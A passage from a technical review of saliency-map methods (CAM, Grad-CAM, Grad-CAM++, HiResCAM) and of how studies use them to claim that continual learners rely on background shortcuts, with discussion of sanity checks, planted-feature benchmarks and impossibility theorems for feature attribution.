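This happens because the two methods sum the evidence and remove negative values in a different order. Grad-CAM first adds up the evidence for and against the class in each cell, then sets negative totals to zero. Grad-CAM++ sets negative gradients to zero first, so nothing cancels the positive evidence in the same cell. If the activations cannot be negative, as after a ReLU layer, the final ReLU in Grad-CAM++ has no effect, and the map is bright wherever any channel with a positive weight is active.

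Training on a sequence of classes could easily produce weights like these. Suppose the network first learns airplanes and gives positive airplane weights to several channels that respond to sky. When it later learns birds, each training step on a bird photograph lowers the airplane weight of every active channel in proportion to its mean activation. Some of the sky channels may end up with negative weights while others stay positive. A Grad-CAM++ map for "airplane" would still highlight the sky, even if the sky's overall effect on the airplane score had become negative.

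The dark sky in the Grad-CAM map can also be misleading. Removing the sky would double the score, so the network does respond to it, but only the CAM map or Grad-CAM's reversed companion map would show this.

### Grad-CAM with positive gradients

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, find several errors in the derivation of the position weights. The derivation starts from only one equation per class but has a separate unknown for every cell of every channel, so there are infinitely many solutions. It also treats the position weights as constants when differentiating, although they depend on the activations. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving $\alpha x = x^2$ by differentiating both sides and concluding that $\alpha = 2x$. The choice of $e^{s_c}$ is also arbitrary, because $e^{\lambda s_c}$ would be just as smooth for any positive $\lambda$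 but would give different weights.

In the example with the sky and the wing, the weighted sum of the channels is 8/3 of $Y_c$, so the weights do not satisfy the equation they come from, in which that sum equals $Y_c$.

A formula with a faulty derivation can still be useful, so Lerma and Lucas also examined how this one behaves. They ran 10,000 ImageNet-style photographs through VGG-16 and found that the position weights were nearly always close to 1/2. In one sample image, most were between 0.48 and 0.53. If the weights are about equal, Grad-CAM++ amounts to Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed before averaging.

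Lerma and Lucas tested this by multiplying each photograph by its saliency map, which blackened the regions where the map was dark, and feeding the result into the network. The more probability the network still gave to the correct class, the better the map scored. With gradients of the score before softmax, Grad-CAM++ did 1.24 times as well as Grad-CAM, and the version with positive gradients did 1.16 times as well. With gradients taken after softmax, the figures were 1.27 and 1.25. They needed the test only to compare the methods, and methods that produce similar maps will get similar results on it whether or not it measures faithfulness.

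The position weights occasionally reached extreme values, above 500,000 in one case, because the formula's denominator can get close to zero. This is probably harmless in most convolutional networks. If the activations are never negative, the denominator can only approach zero where the gradient is negative, and there the position weight is multiplied by the ReLU of the gradient, which is zero.

Removing negative gradients may also explain more simply why Grad-CAM++ covers objects more fully. On photographs from the PASCAL VOC dataset, Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured how well the bright region of each map overlapped with a box around the object. With no brightness threshold, the two methods scored almost the same, at 0.34 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.33 for Grad-CAM. With a threshold of half the maximum brightness, the scores were 0.28 and 0.16. Grad-CAM++ maps stay bright over a larger area,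 which helps them cover a whole snake. This is a drawback when checking whether a network uses the background, because removing negative gradients can brighten the background too.

The method's name doesn't always identify the rule used to produce a map. Lerma and Lucas found software that removes negative gradients but still labels the result Grad-CAM.

### Target layer and resolution

The target layer is the layer whose channels the method adds up. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer, where the channels respond to parts of objects and still retain spatial information. Earlier layers have finer grids, but their maps locate the object less well, and in a 200-layer ResNet the maps from earlier stages failed to pick out the right animal. The *Introduction* in the documentation of pytorch-grad-cam, a software library for such maps, likewise suggests the last block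 of a ResNet-18. The library also lets users average the maps of several layers if they are unsure which will perform best.

The resolution of the last layer's grid depends on the version of the network. A standard ResNet-18 halves the width and height of its input five times, so a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a grid of seven by seven cells. *Remembering for the Right Reasons* (Ebrahimi, Petryk and colleagues, 2020) reports this grid size for its continual learner. A CIFAR image of 32 by 32 pixels would become a single cell, and a saliency map with one cell can't show which part of the image mattered. The usual version for CIFAR therefore drops the first two halvings. In OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmpretrain.models.backbones.resnet_cifar*, for example, the first layer moves its filters one pixel at a time and no pooling follows it. The three remaining halvings produce a grid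 of four by four cells.

The last layer then has 16 cells, each covering eight by eight pixels. A wing or a cat's ear in a CIFAR image can easily be smaller than that, and many cells will contain both object and background. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM missed thin bicycles even with 14 by 14 cells, and they attributed this to the low resolution.

A cell's position on the grid is also only a rough guide to what it responds to. Each convolution computes a cell's value from a group of neighbouring cells in the previous layer. After the 17 convolutions in this network's main path, the area that can influence one cell measures 109 by 109 pixels, much larger than the whole image. Pixels near the centre of that area usually have the most influence, but a bright cell over the sky may still get part of its value from the wing next to it.

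Wei and colleagues do not name the target layer in the captions of their maps, the text about them, or the supplement. The instructions published with their code give only the commands for training. If they followed the usual practice with a CIFAR version of ResNet-18, their maps have 16 cells.

### Target class

Each saliency map is computed for one class score. Zhou and colleagues show this with a photograph of a domed building, where the map for "dome" is bright on the round upper part and the map for "palace" is bright on the flat lower part. The pytorch-grad-cam library uses the class with the highest score unless the user picks another, while Ebrahimi and colleagues use the correct class.

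A map for the predicted class and a map for the correct class are the same when the network is right. Wei and colleagues say that the networks in their comparison predict the correct class, so the choice should not affect their maps. But it matters when someone follows one image through a sequence of tasks. If a network starts to label an airplane photograph from an earlier task as a ship, the default setting switches from a map for "airplane" to a map for "ship". The map could then change a great deal even if the channels and weights behind the airplane score had stayed the same.

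A map for one class also leaves out a channel's effect on the scores of other classes. In the earlier example of airplanes and birds, the blue channel has a weight of 1 for airplane and 1.5 for bird, so the sky is bright on the airplane map even though it changes the prediction to "bird". Chattopadhyay and colleagues also derived a version of Grad-CAM++ that starts from the softmax probability instead of $e^{s_c}$. Its gradient subtracts the channel's average effect on all class scores, weighted by the class probabilities. For the blue channel, if airplane and bird are the only classes, this gives $1 - (p_{airplane} + 1.5\,p_{bird})$, or $-0.5\,p_{bird}$, which is negative, so the channel would drop out of the airplane map.

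### Rescaling and enlargement

Before display, software usually stretches each map so that its lowest cell becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1:

$$M'(i,j) = \frac{M(i,j) - \min M}{\max M - \min M}$$

Every map then has a fully bright spot, however weak the evidence was. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability of nearly 1. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 0.40 to about $10^{-20}$, but the Grad-CAM map for that class still highlighted the dog. They present this as evidence that the method is robust, but it also means that a crisp bright region does not show that the network favours the class.

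Rescaling makes it hard to compare two networks. Suppose one has a raw value of 2 on the sky and 4 on the wing, and another has 2 on the sky and 20 on the wing. The sky has a brightness of 0.5 in the first map and 0.1 in the second, although its raw value is the same. The sky's share is smaller in the second map, which may well be an improvement, but the second network still responds to it. Subtracting the minimum can hide evidence completely. A map with raw values of 5, 5, 6 and 5 becomes 0, 0, 1 and 0, so three quarters of the image appears to have played no part.

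The colour scale next to Wei and colleagues' maps runs from 0 to 1, which suggests that they rescaled each map, but they do not give the rule. If they rescaled each map, a darker sky in their method's maps than in ER's could come from a weaker response to the sky or a stronger response to the airplane.

The last step enlarges the map to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation, which gradually blends the values between the centres of neighbouring cells. Halfway between a cell with value 1 and a cell with value 0, the brightness is 0.5. With a four-by-four grid, the centres are eight pixels apart in the enlarged map, so brightness from a wing cell can spread well into a neighbouring sky cell whose own value is zero. The enlarged map therefore looks much more detailed than the 16 values used to make it.

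The pytorch-grad-cam library has an option for further smoothing, which averages the maps of several flipped and brightened copies of the image. According to the library's documentation, this has the effect of "better centering the CAM around the objects". That may make a nicer illustration, but it would bias a study of whether networks rely on objects or on backgrounds.

### Vision transformers

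Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which don't have the channels of a convolutional network. They cut the image into square patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token. In every block of the network, an operation called attention combines information from different tokens. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 tokens, which form a 14 by 14 grid when arranged like their patches in the image. The first number of every token makes up the first channel, the second number the second channel, and so on. The saliency methods can then treat these channels like convolutional ones.

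How well this works depends on how the transformer computes its prediction. Some models average all patch tokens and apply a linear layer to the result. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) points out that the CAM formula applies unchanged to these models and that the mean of the map is again the class score.

Other models add a class token, which gathers information from the patches, and compute the scores from that token alone. After the last exchange between tokens, the patch tokens no longer affect the scores, so their gradients are zero and Grad-CAM would produce an empty map. The target layer therefore has to come before that exchange, and the layer suggested in pytorch-grad-cam is the normalisation step just before the attention in the last block. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* computes its maps without gradients, by discarding the class token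 and multiplying the final patch tokens by the weights of the class. If a model computes its scores from the class token only, such a map shows which patches resemble the class, but its cells do not add up to the score.

By the last blocks, attention has mixed information from all over the image into every token. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), a review of the variants in use, warns that arranging tokens in a grid for display does not imply that the transformer represents space that way. It also finds that where the tokens are taken from can substantially change the map.

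Grad-CAM++ also has a closed form that assumes only linear and ReLU layers lie between the target layer and the score, which is not true of a network with attention there. Values after a normalisation step can be negative, so the denominator of the position weight can come close to zero where the gradient is positive. The ReLU then no longer removes the extreme values that Lerma and Lucas observed.

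## What saliency maps of continual learners have shown

### Sky behind an airplane and a bird

Wei and colleagues compared Grad-CAM++ maps of three networks to show that online continual learners take shortcuts. The networks had learned Split CIFAR-10 task by task, each with 200 stored images. One used ER, one used DVC, and one used OnPro, the group's own method, which trains with prototypes (averages of a class's feature vectors). The maps are for training images that all three networks classify correctly.

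ER's saliency maps highlight the sky for both an airplane from the first task and a bird from the second. DVC's maps fall partly on the object, and OnPro's fall on the object. Wei and colleagues write that ER tends to take shortcuts in every task, and they treat this as the reason it "forgets almost all the knowledge of the old classes".

They don't say how they chose the images in this figure. For a second figure, in the supplement, they picked "several" images at random from all ten classes, and they conclude from it that shortcut learning is widespread. Neither figure comes with a count of the maps that fall on the background or a score for how much of each map falls there. CIFAR-10 doesn't include outlines of its objects, so someone would have had to draw them to compute a score.

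A few images could support the word "widespread" if they were a fair sample. If ten randomly picked images all showed the problem, we could be 95% confident that at least 74% of all images have it. But ER would almost never classify all ten random images correctly, because its average test accuracy with this buffer was 20.9%. Presumably Wei and colleagues picked from the images that all three networks got right.

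Such images are unusual for ER. If it got 90% of the last task right, its average of 20.9% over five tasks means it averaged only 3.6% on the other four. An airplane that ER still recognises after the fifth task may well be one of the 200 stored images. The networks replayed 64 stored images at every step, so an airplane that stayed in the buffer through the four later tasks was used in more than a thousand steps, while most training images appeared once. The maps may therefore show how ER treats images it has nearly memorised. Maps of the many airplanes it misclassifies would show more about forgetting, but the figures don't include any.

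### Grass behind a dog

Kim and colleagues tracked ER's saliency maps during training. They used Split ImageNet-9, which groups ImageNet photographs into broad classes with about 4,500 images each. Its four tasks are dogs and birds, vehicles and reptiles, carnivores and insects, and instruments and fish. The buffer held 500 images. They compared plain ER with ER plus their own method, DropTop, which blanks out the most active regions of a feature map during training.

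In an image of a dog on grass, ER's map gets brighter on the grass as training goes on, while the map of the network with DropTop shifts to the dog. In another example, ER's map covers only part of a leopard's face, while DropTop's map spreads to the whole animal. The appendix includes more examples, such as a fish for which ER's map highlights little more than the eye. Kim and colleagues count the face and the eye as shortcuts too, although both are part of the animal. They conclude that ER relies more and more on shortcuts during training but do not report how many images show this pattern.

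These are activation maps, not Grad-CAM++ maps. The captions give no formula, but an activation map usually averages the $K$ channels of a layer without any class weights:

$$M^{act}(i,j) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k A^k_{ij}$$

DropTop itself multiplies the feature maps of the first and last layers, then uses an average of this kind to decide what to blank out. Without class weights, a channel that lowers the dog score brightens the map as much as one that raises it. In the earlier example with three channels, the sky lowered the airplane score, and Grad-CAM++ showed it half as bright as the wing. A plain average gives both the value 4/3, so the sky would look as bright as the wing. Kim and colleagues' maps therefore show that ER's features respond strongly to grass, but not whether that response affects the answer "dog".

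Another problem with the DropTop comparison is that repeatedly blanking out the most active regions will tend to spread activity over more of the image, whether or not those regions were shortcuts. Activity in the leopard map would probably have spread to the body even if the face had been a good feature.

In another figure, Kim and colleagues draw histograms of how many highly active features lie in the background, using ImageNet-9's annotations that separate the background from the object. They use the histograms to explain when DropTop should blank out more or less, but do not measure how ER changes over time.

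### Two claims to be first

Wei and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both claim to be first, but their claims apply only to the online setting. Lesort in 2022, and Lee, Jung and Moon in early 2023, had already written about spurious features in continual learning more generally. Kim and colleagues cite neither of these earlier works. They also don't cite Wei and colleagues' August 2023 paper, so the two groups probably worked independently.

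In 2020, Ebrahimi and colleagues had already used saliency maps to count how often a continual learner focuses on "the background or other objects in the image".

### Counting peaks on birds

Ebrahimi and colleagues used CUB-200, which contains photographs of 200 bird species and an outline of the bird in each photograph. A ResNet-18 first learned 100 species from 3,000 photographs. It then learned the other 100 in ten tasks of ten species, with only five photographs per species. The buffer kept four photographs of each early species and one of each later species. The network trained on each task's data many times, so this was not online continual learning.

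They measured where the network focused with the pointing game, a test from earlier work on saliency maps. For every test photograph, they computed a Grad-CAM map and found its brightest point. If the point lies inside the outline of the bird, it is a hit, and otherwise it is a miss. Let $R_{n,i}$ be the percentage of hits on the test photographs of task $i$ after the network has learned task $n$. Pointing-game accuracy (PG-ACC) is the average percentage of hits after the last task $T$:

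$$\text{PG-ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{T,i}$$

Pointing-game backward transfer (PG-BWT) is the average change since the network learned each task:

$$\text{PG-BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\big(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\big)$$

A negative value means that the brightest point has moved off the bird in some photographs, after subtracting those where it has moved onto it. Neither measure depends on whether the network names the right species. Two further measures do:

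$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct answers that are hits}}{\text{all correct answers}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct answers that are hits}}{\text{all hits}}$$

An invented set of 100 photographs shows the difference:

| | Brightest point on the bird | Brightest point elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Correct species | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong species | 20 | 30 |

There are 60 hits, so pointing-game accuracy is 60%. Precision is 40/50, or 80%, and recall is 40/60, or 67%. Low precision means the peak is off the bird for many correct answers, the pattern Wei and colleagues later illustrated with airplanes. Low recall means the network often names the wrong species even when the peak is on the bird.

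Ebrahimi and colleagues tested ER and TOPIC, a method designed for tasks with few examples. They ran each with and without their own addition, RRR, which stores the saliency maps of the buffered images and penalises later changes to those maps.

| | ER | ER + RRR | TOPIC | TOPIC + RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG-ACC (%) | 54.0 | 58.5 | 72.7 | 74.2 |
| PG-BWT (points) | −17.4 | −15.6 | −0.9 | −2.1 |
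| Precision just after each task (%) | 80.0 | 82.1 | 91.0 | 92.8 |
| Precision after the last task (%) | 68.9 | 70.3 | 88.4 | 89.1 |
| Recall just after each task (%) | 64.1 | 64.2 | 98.1 | 99.6 |
| Recall after the last task (%) | 65.1 | 66.8 | 97.4 | 99.2 |

With ER, the percentage of hits on a task fell by an average of 17.4 points from when the model learned it to the end of training. Precision, the share of correct answers in which the brightest point was on the bird, fell from 80.0% to 68.9%, so it was still on the bird in most correct answers. These figures are much better evidence than a few chosen images because they come from the whole test set and a fixed rule.

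The choice between ER and TOPIC mattered more than adding RRR. TOPIC had 18.7 points more hits than ER at the end, while RRR added 4.5 points to ER and 1.5 to TOPIC. RRR did not make precision more stable. ER's precision fell by 11.1 points without RRR and 11.8 with it, and TOPIC's fell by 2.6 points without it and 3.7 with it. TOPIC's loss of hits was also slightly larger with RRR. The networks with RRR scored higher at the end partly because they already scored higher just after each task. Most of these differences are small, and the pointing-game results have no error bars.

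Some of the numbers are hard to reconcile. If 72.7% of TOPIC's maps were hits and 97.4% of the hits came with a correct answer, TOPIC must have named the right species in at least 70% of the photographs, averaged over tasks. But elsewhere in the paper, its accuracy on all 200 species after the last task is 26.2%. For ER, the table implies an accuracy of roughly 50%, compared with 19.8% elsewhere. Perhaps the networks had to choose only among the species of a single task in this analysis, which would be much easier. The discrepancy casts some doubt on the precision and recall figures, but not on PG-ACC and PG-BWT, which do not use the network's answers.

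The pointing game is also a crude measure. It uses only the brightest point of each map, so a map that peaks on the bird's eye is a hit even if the leaves are bright too. A map that covers only the eye is also a hit, although Kim and colleagues would call it a shortcut. The cells of the seven-by-seven map are large, so a peak just outside the bird's outline could belong to a cell that is mostly bird. Ebrahimi and colleagues give no baseline, such as how often the centre of the photograph would be a hit, which could be high because photographers tend to put the bird near the middle. These problems affect the level of the scores more than the change over time, since the photographs of a task stay the same.

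Ebrahimi and colleagues also show the maps of one test photograph from the second task, recomputed after tasks 5, 7, 9 and 11. With plain ER, the bright region moves and the network starts to name the wrong species. With RRR, the region stays in nearly the same place, and the network names the wrong species only after task 5. They take this as support for the idea that keeping the original map helps keep the original accuracy. A single photograph cannot show whether one change caused the other or whether both followed from the same changes in the weights.

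### Newer methods and pretrained transformers

Work from 2026 often calls these changes explanation drift, meaning that the saliency map of the same image changes as the model learns later tasks. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) repeats the earlier diagnosis for recent methods. In its first figure, the saliency map for an image of an electric guitar is bright on parts of the background after the model is trained in sequence with PLAN, a recent method for pretrained vision transformers.

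They credit Ebrahimi and colleagues with showing that models keep their accuracy while their attention silently shifts to spurious features. That overstates the earlier result, because ER's accuracy in those experiments fell from 67.8% after the first task to 19.8% after the last, as the number of species doubled. The drop in precision does suggest that a larger share of the remaining correct answers had a saliency peak outside the bird.

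Elisha and colleagues also measure how well the maps of several methods overlap with the bird outlines in CUB, for both a ResNet-18 and a pretrained transformer. They report one score per method, which shows which methods have maps that fit the birds better, but not whether any map moved from the bird to the background during training.

Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Retention for Continual Learning with Vision Transformers*, measure movement directly. Their maps show how strongly the class token of a pretrained transformer draws on each image patch, combined over successive blocks. Let $U_t(x)$ be the map of image $x$ after task $t$. For images from the first task, they compute

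$$\text{drift}_t(x) = \frac{\lVert U_t(x) - U_1(x)\rVert_F}{\lVert U_1(x)\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared values. By the end of training, drift was 25.9% with plain fine-tuning and 6.0% with their method, which blocks weight updates linked to the regions that mattered for old tasks.

This measure does not distinguish the object from the background. A shift of attention from a cat's head to its tail can add as much drift as a shift from its head to the sofa. If every value in a map shrank by a quarter, drift would be 25% even though the bright regions had not moved. The result shows that attention changes a good deal under plain fine-tuning, but not that it moves to background cues.

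One of Lu and colleagues' control experiments weakens their claim that attention drift is a primary source of forgetting. When they protected randomly chosen regions instead of those with high attention, forgetting on a ten-task version of ImageNet-R, a dataset of artistic renditions, was 4.2 points, compared with 4.8 for the full method. Accuracy was much lower with random regions, at 73.3% instead of 81.2%, so protecting high-attention regions clearly helped, but apparently not by reducing forgetting.

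Attention can also change for reasons that have little to do with forgetting. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions, which can classify many kinds of images without further training. Fine-tuning it on one dataset can damage this ability. The study measured whether attention became broader or more concentrated in 84 fine-tuning runs, using versions of CLIP that divide images into larger or smaller patches. With the larger patches, the late blocks broadened their attention in seven of eight configurations on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, and in none of eight on a set of pet photographs. With the smaller patches, they did so in five of six configurations on EuroSAT and three of six on the pet photographs. The study concludes that the direction of the change reflects the task and the size of the training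 steps, not how much the model forgot. A satellite image of farmland has no single object to focus on, so broader attention may suit the task.

Some recent continual learners avoid this kind of drift by freezing the pretrained network and training only small parts on top of it. *Drift-adaptive Representation Preservation for Domain-Incremental Learning* (2026) shows attention maps from such a frozen network for airplanes in six styles, from photographs to line drawings, and reports that attention concentrates on the airplane rather than the background. Like Wei and colleagues, who reported the opposite, it gives examples but no count of how many images show the pattern. The maps also come from the frozen network alone, so they do not reflect how the parts trained on top weight its features.

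## Whether a saliency map shows what the model relies on

Wei and colleagues go from a bright sky on a saliency map to the conclusion that ER takes shortcuts. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The map reflects what the network computed.
2. The network relies on the bright regions, so changing them would change its answer.
3. A person looking at the map can recognise a shortcut.
4. The images in the figure are typical.
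5. If two networks have different maps, the reason is that they use different features, and not that one is more accurate or that software rescaled the maps.

Researchers outside continual learning have tested several of these premises, mostly with Grad-CAM or older methods and not with Grad-CAM++.

### Maps of randomised networks

An edge detector is a simple program that marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture. It doesn't use a neural network, but its output for a photograph of a bird can look like a convincing explanation of why a network answered "bird". In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests to identify saliency methods that behave like edge detectors.

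"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests of saliency methods. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down to the input, and compares the saliency map at each stage with the original. The second compares the maps of a network trained on the correct labels with those of a network trained on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. The network trained on shuffled labels can only guess on new images. If a method's maps barely change in these tests, they cannot explain what the network has learned.

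Grad-CAM and the plain gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel both passed the weight-randomization test. Guided backpropagation, which also computes a gradient for each pixel but sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU layer, failed because its maps changed very little even when all the weights were random. However, Grad-CAM did not clearly pass on every measure. Its maps for an ImageNet network stayed about as close to the originals as those of guided backpropagation when compared by structural similarity (SSIM), which measures how alike two pictures look.

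Adebayo and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM++, and there is reason to doubt that it would do as well as Grad-CAM. Take a network that ends in average pooling and a linear layer, and replace the class weights $w_k$ with random numbers that have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. A cell of the CAM map, $\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}$, is then equally likely to be positive or negative, so each new set of weights gives a very different map. Grad-CAM++ keeps only the positive weights. If its position weights are about equal, as Lerma and Lucas found, the average value of a cell is proportional to

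$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \max(w_k,0)\,A^k_{ij}\Big] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\sum_k A^k_{ij}$$

The sum on the right is the plain activation map, which contains no information about the class. If 100 channels are about equally active in a cell, the cell's value typically varies by only about 15% around this average across sets of random weights. With ten such channels, it varies by about 46%. Grad-CAM++ maps of a network with random class weights would therefore be bright wherever the last layer is active, including over the sky if the lower layers respond to sky.

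### What the randomisation tests can show

Two replies accept that a map should depend on the network but dispute how much the tests reveal. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can distort the result. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so the maps of a trained and a random network may both highlight it even if the method is sound.

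Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the two networks should have different maps. In one, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both halves for the random network. So the method passed this test after failing the original one. They give examples without a count, but these show that the outcome can depend on the task.

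Binder, Weber and colleagues point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that a method can get an excellent score on these checks by producing noise. Random maps barely resemble each other, so they appear very sensitive to the weights. A faithful map should keep some of its structure when the upper layers are randomized, because the lower layers are still trained. If the lower layers filter out a feature, for example, the upper layers can't use it.

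Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose one group of activations is ten times as large as another group of the same size, and both feed into a neuron with random weights. By Binder and colleagues' formula, when the stronger group's contribution is positive, the weaker group has about a 3% chance of contributing more. Skip connections in a ResNet preserve even more, because they carry a layer's input past it unchanged. When the researchers randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, its class scores remained clearly correlated with the original ones.

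Binder and colleagues also compared methods by blurring the 30 regions that each map ranked highest, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Guided backpropagation was substantially better than plain gradients at finding regions where blurring lowered the class probability. The randomisation tests had ranked the two methods the other way round. Blurred images are unusual too, so this test is also imperfect. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only as a pass-or-fail test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still applies randomisation to the maps of a new transformer. Passing the test shows that a method is not just detecting edges, but it doesn't show that the network used the bright regions.

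### Bright regions that the network did not use

*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) shows how Grad-CAM can highlight the wrong place. Suppose a channel has an activation of 1 in two cells, one over the sky and one over a wing. The gradient of the airplane score is −1 in the sky cell and 3 in the wing cell, so the sky lowers the score and the wing raises it. Grad-CAM averages the two gradients to get a channel weight of 1, so both cells appear equally bright.

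Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by the gradient in its own cell before adding up the channels:

$$M^{HR}_c(i,j) = \sum_k \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

This gives −1 for the sky and 3 for the wing. If the last convolutional layer feeds directly into a single linear layer, the cells' values add up to the class score, apart from the constant $b_c$, so the map shows exactly how much each cell contributed.

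Draelos and Carin also asked online workers to compare the two kinds of map for 250 randomly chosen image-class pairs. For airplanes, the workers judged Grad-CAM's bright region to be larger 63% of the time and HiResCAM's 14% of the time. On some chest scans, Grad-CAM made it seem that a network had used the heart or the body wall to detect lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

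This criticism does not apply to Grad-CAM maps of the last layer in the ResNet-18 networks that Wei and colleagues used. Averaging the gradients loses nothing in a network with average pooling, and Draelos and Carin prove that in such a network HiResCAM gives the same map as CAM and Grad-CAM after rescaling, as long as negative values are treated the same way. Grad-CAM++ can still differ, as in the earlier example of the sky and the wing. Wei and colleagues could have used CAM, which takes as little computation and is exact for the last-layer cells of these networks, though not for pixels.

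Judging a saliency method by whether its maps fall on the object assumes that the network uses the object, which *AttributionLab* (2023) describes as a form of confirmation bias. If a network recognises boats by the water, a faithful map should be bright on the water. Draelos and Carin argue that the overlap between maps and objects can reveal something about a network only if the maps are already known to be faithful. The same caution applies to OnPro's Grad-CAM++ maps, because falling on the airplane rather than the sky does not show that a map is faithful.

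### Planted features

To test whether the bright regions of a saliency map show what a network relies on, researchers need networks for which they already know the answer. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each of the ten object types appeared equally often in each of the ten scene types. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. When they removed the objects, the first network's accuracy fell to 9.7%, about chance, while the second's was 95.5%, slightly higher than before.

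A good saliency method should therefore make the object much brighter for the first network than for the second. Grad-CAM showed the largest difference of the methods they compared. In a finer test, they trained ten scene networks and varied how many scene classes always contained a dog. When only bamboo forests did, the dog was a useful cue, and removing it lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. Accuracy fell only from 95% to 93% when all ten classes contained a dog, which made it useless as a cue. The dog's brightness in Grad-CAM maps closely followed this pattern, but it changed much less with the other methods.

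Grad-CAM also produced few false positives. Yang and Kim added dogs to images, adjusting each dog so that the class scores stayed nearly the same. Most methods still made the dog's region much brighter in over 80% of the images, but Grad-CAM and plain gradients did not. Because the networks were ResNet-50s, which end in average pooling, this is good evidence for Grad-CAM on the kind of network that continual learners often use.

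Zhou, Booth and colleagues set a harder test in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021). They had noticed that a network may not need a planted cue even when the cue predicts the label perfectly. On an earlier dataset of dogs and birds with matching backgrounds, a network did well with the object alone, the background alone, or both. So even if every airplane in a training set had sky behind it, the network might not need the sky.

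To force a network to use the planted cue, they took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned the labels at random. They then altered only the photographs with one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring the edges. The species no longer helped predict the label, so a network with nearly perfect accuracy had to be using the alteration. With $s_i$ as the value of pixel $i$ in the saliency map and $F$ as the region where alterations could occur, they measured the share of the map inside that region:

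$$\text{Attr}\%(F) = \frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|}$$

Seventy of the 100 networks reached more than 95% accuracy, so for them the share of each map's total inside the region should have been close to 100%. None of the five methods, including Grad-CAM, achieved that consistently. When the region covered 40% of the image, the best method, SHAP, put an average of 69% of its total inside the region. A map with random values would have put 40% there.

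The share should also have risen during training, as a network came to depend more on the alteration, but with most methods and alterations it rose only slightly or erratically. Maps from successive stages of training, like those Kim and colleagues use to show ER's map brightening on the grass, may therefore not show accurately how reliance changes. The methods also tended to identify the area where a watermark would appear better in images that had the watermark than in images that lacked it, although a network can use its absence to choose the other label. Similarly, a network might label a photograph "automobile" because there is no sky, which a saliency map could hardly show.

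These results are compatible with those of Yang and Kim. Grad-CAM can be good at showing which of two networks relies more on a dog, even if it misjudges how much each part of a single image matters. Some of the shortfall may also come from Grad-CAM's coarse grid.

Zhou and colleagues also point out that if someone cuts a dog out of a photograph, the remaining background still contains the dog's outline. So when a saliency map highlights the sky along the edge of an airplane, the network may be responding to the airplane's shape.

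Even a map that gives exact contributions to the score doesn't show whether removing a region would change the network's answer. Suppose the wing contributes 4 to the airplane score and the sky contributes 2, so the sky is half as bright as the wing on the map. The next-best class scores 3. If someone removes the sky and the other scores stay the same, airplane still wins by 4 to 3.

### Impossibility theorems

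*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau and colleagues, proves that for a large family of methods, those that are complete and linear, the importance value of a feature can give no information about how the network responds to small changes in it. A method is complete if the values of all features add up to the difference between the network's output and a reference output. It is linear if its values for the sum of two networks are the sums of its values for each.

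Whatever importance value a feature has, the network's score could respond in any way to small changes in that feature. For example, suppose the airplane score depends only on the sky's blueness, which runs from 0 (grey) to 1 (deep blue). In network A, the score rises steadily from 0 to 1. In network B, it rises from 0 to 2 at medium blue, then falls to 1 at deep blue. If the photograph has a deep blue sky and the reference is grey, a complete method gives the sky a value of 1 in both networks. But making the sky slightly greyer lowers the score in A and raises it in B. Someone who knows only the importance value has to guess whether the score will rise or fall.

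The value in this example does correctly predict the effect of replacing the blue sky with a grey one. Whether a network relies on the sky therefore depends partly on which change one has in mind. With more than one feature, interactions can make the effects of even large changes hard to predict from the values.

The theorems assume that the network can be a complicated function, which *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes as one with many piecewise-linear parts. *Sum-of-Parts* proves a related result for very simple functions that involve just one group of correlated features. Assigning importance to the features one at a time fails for these functions, but assigning it to groups can work. This suggests that it may be safer to ask whether the model relies on the sky as a whole than to ask about each patch of it.

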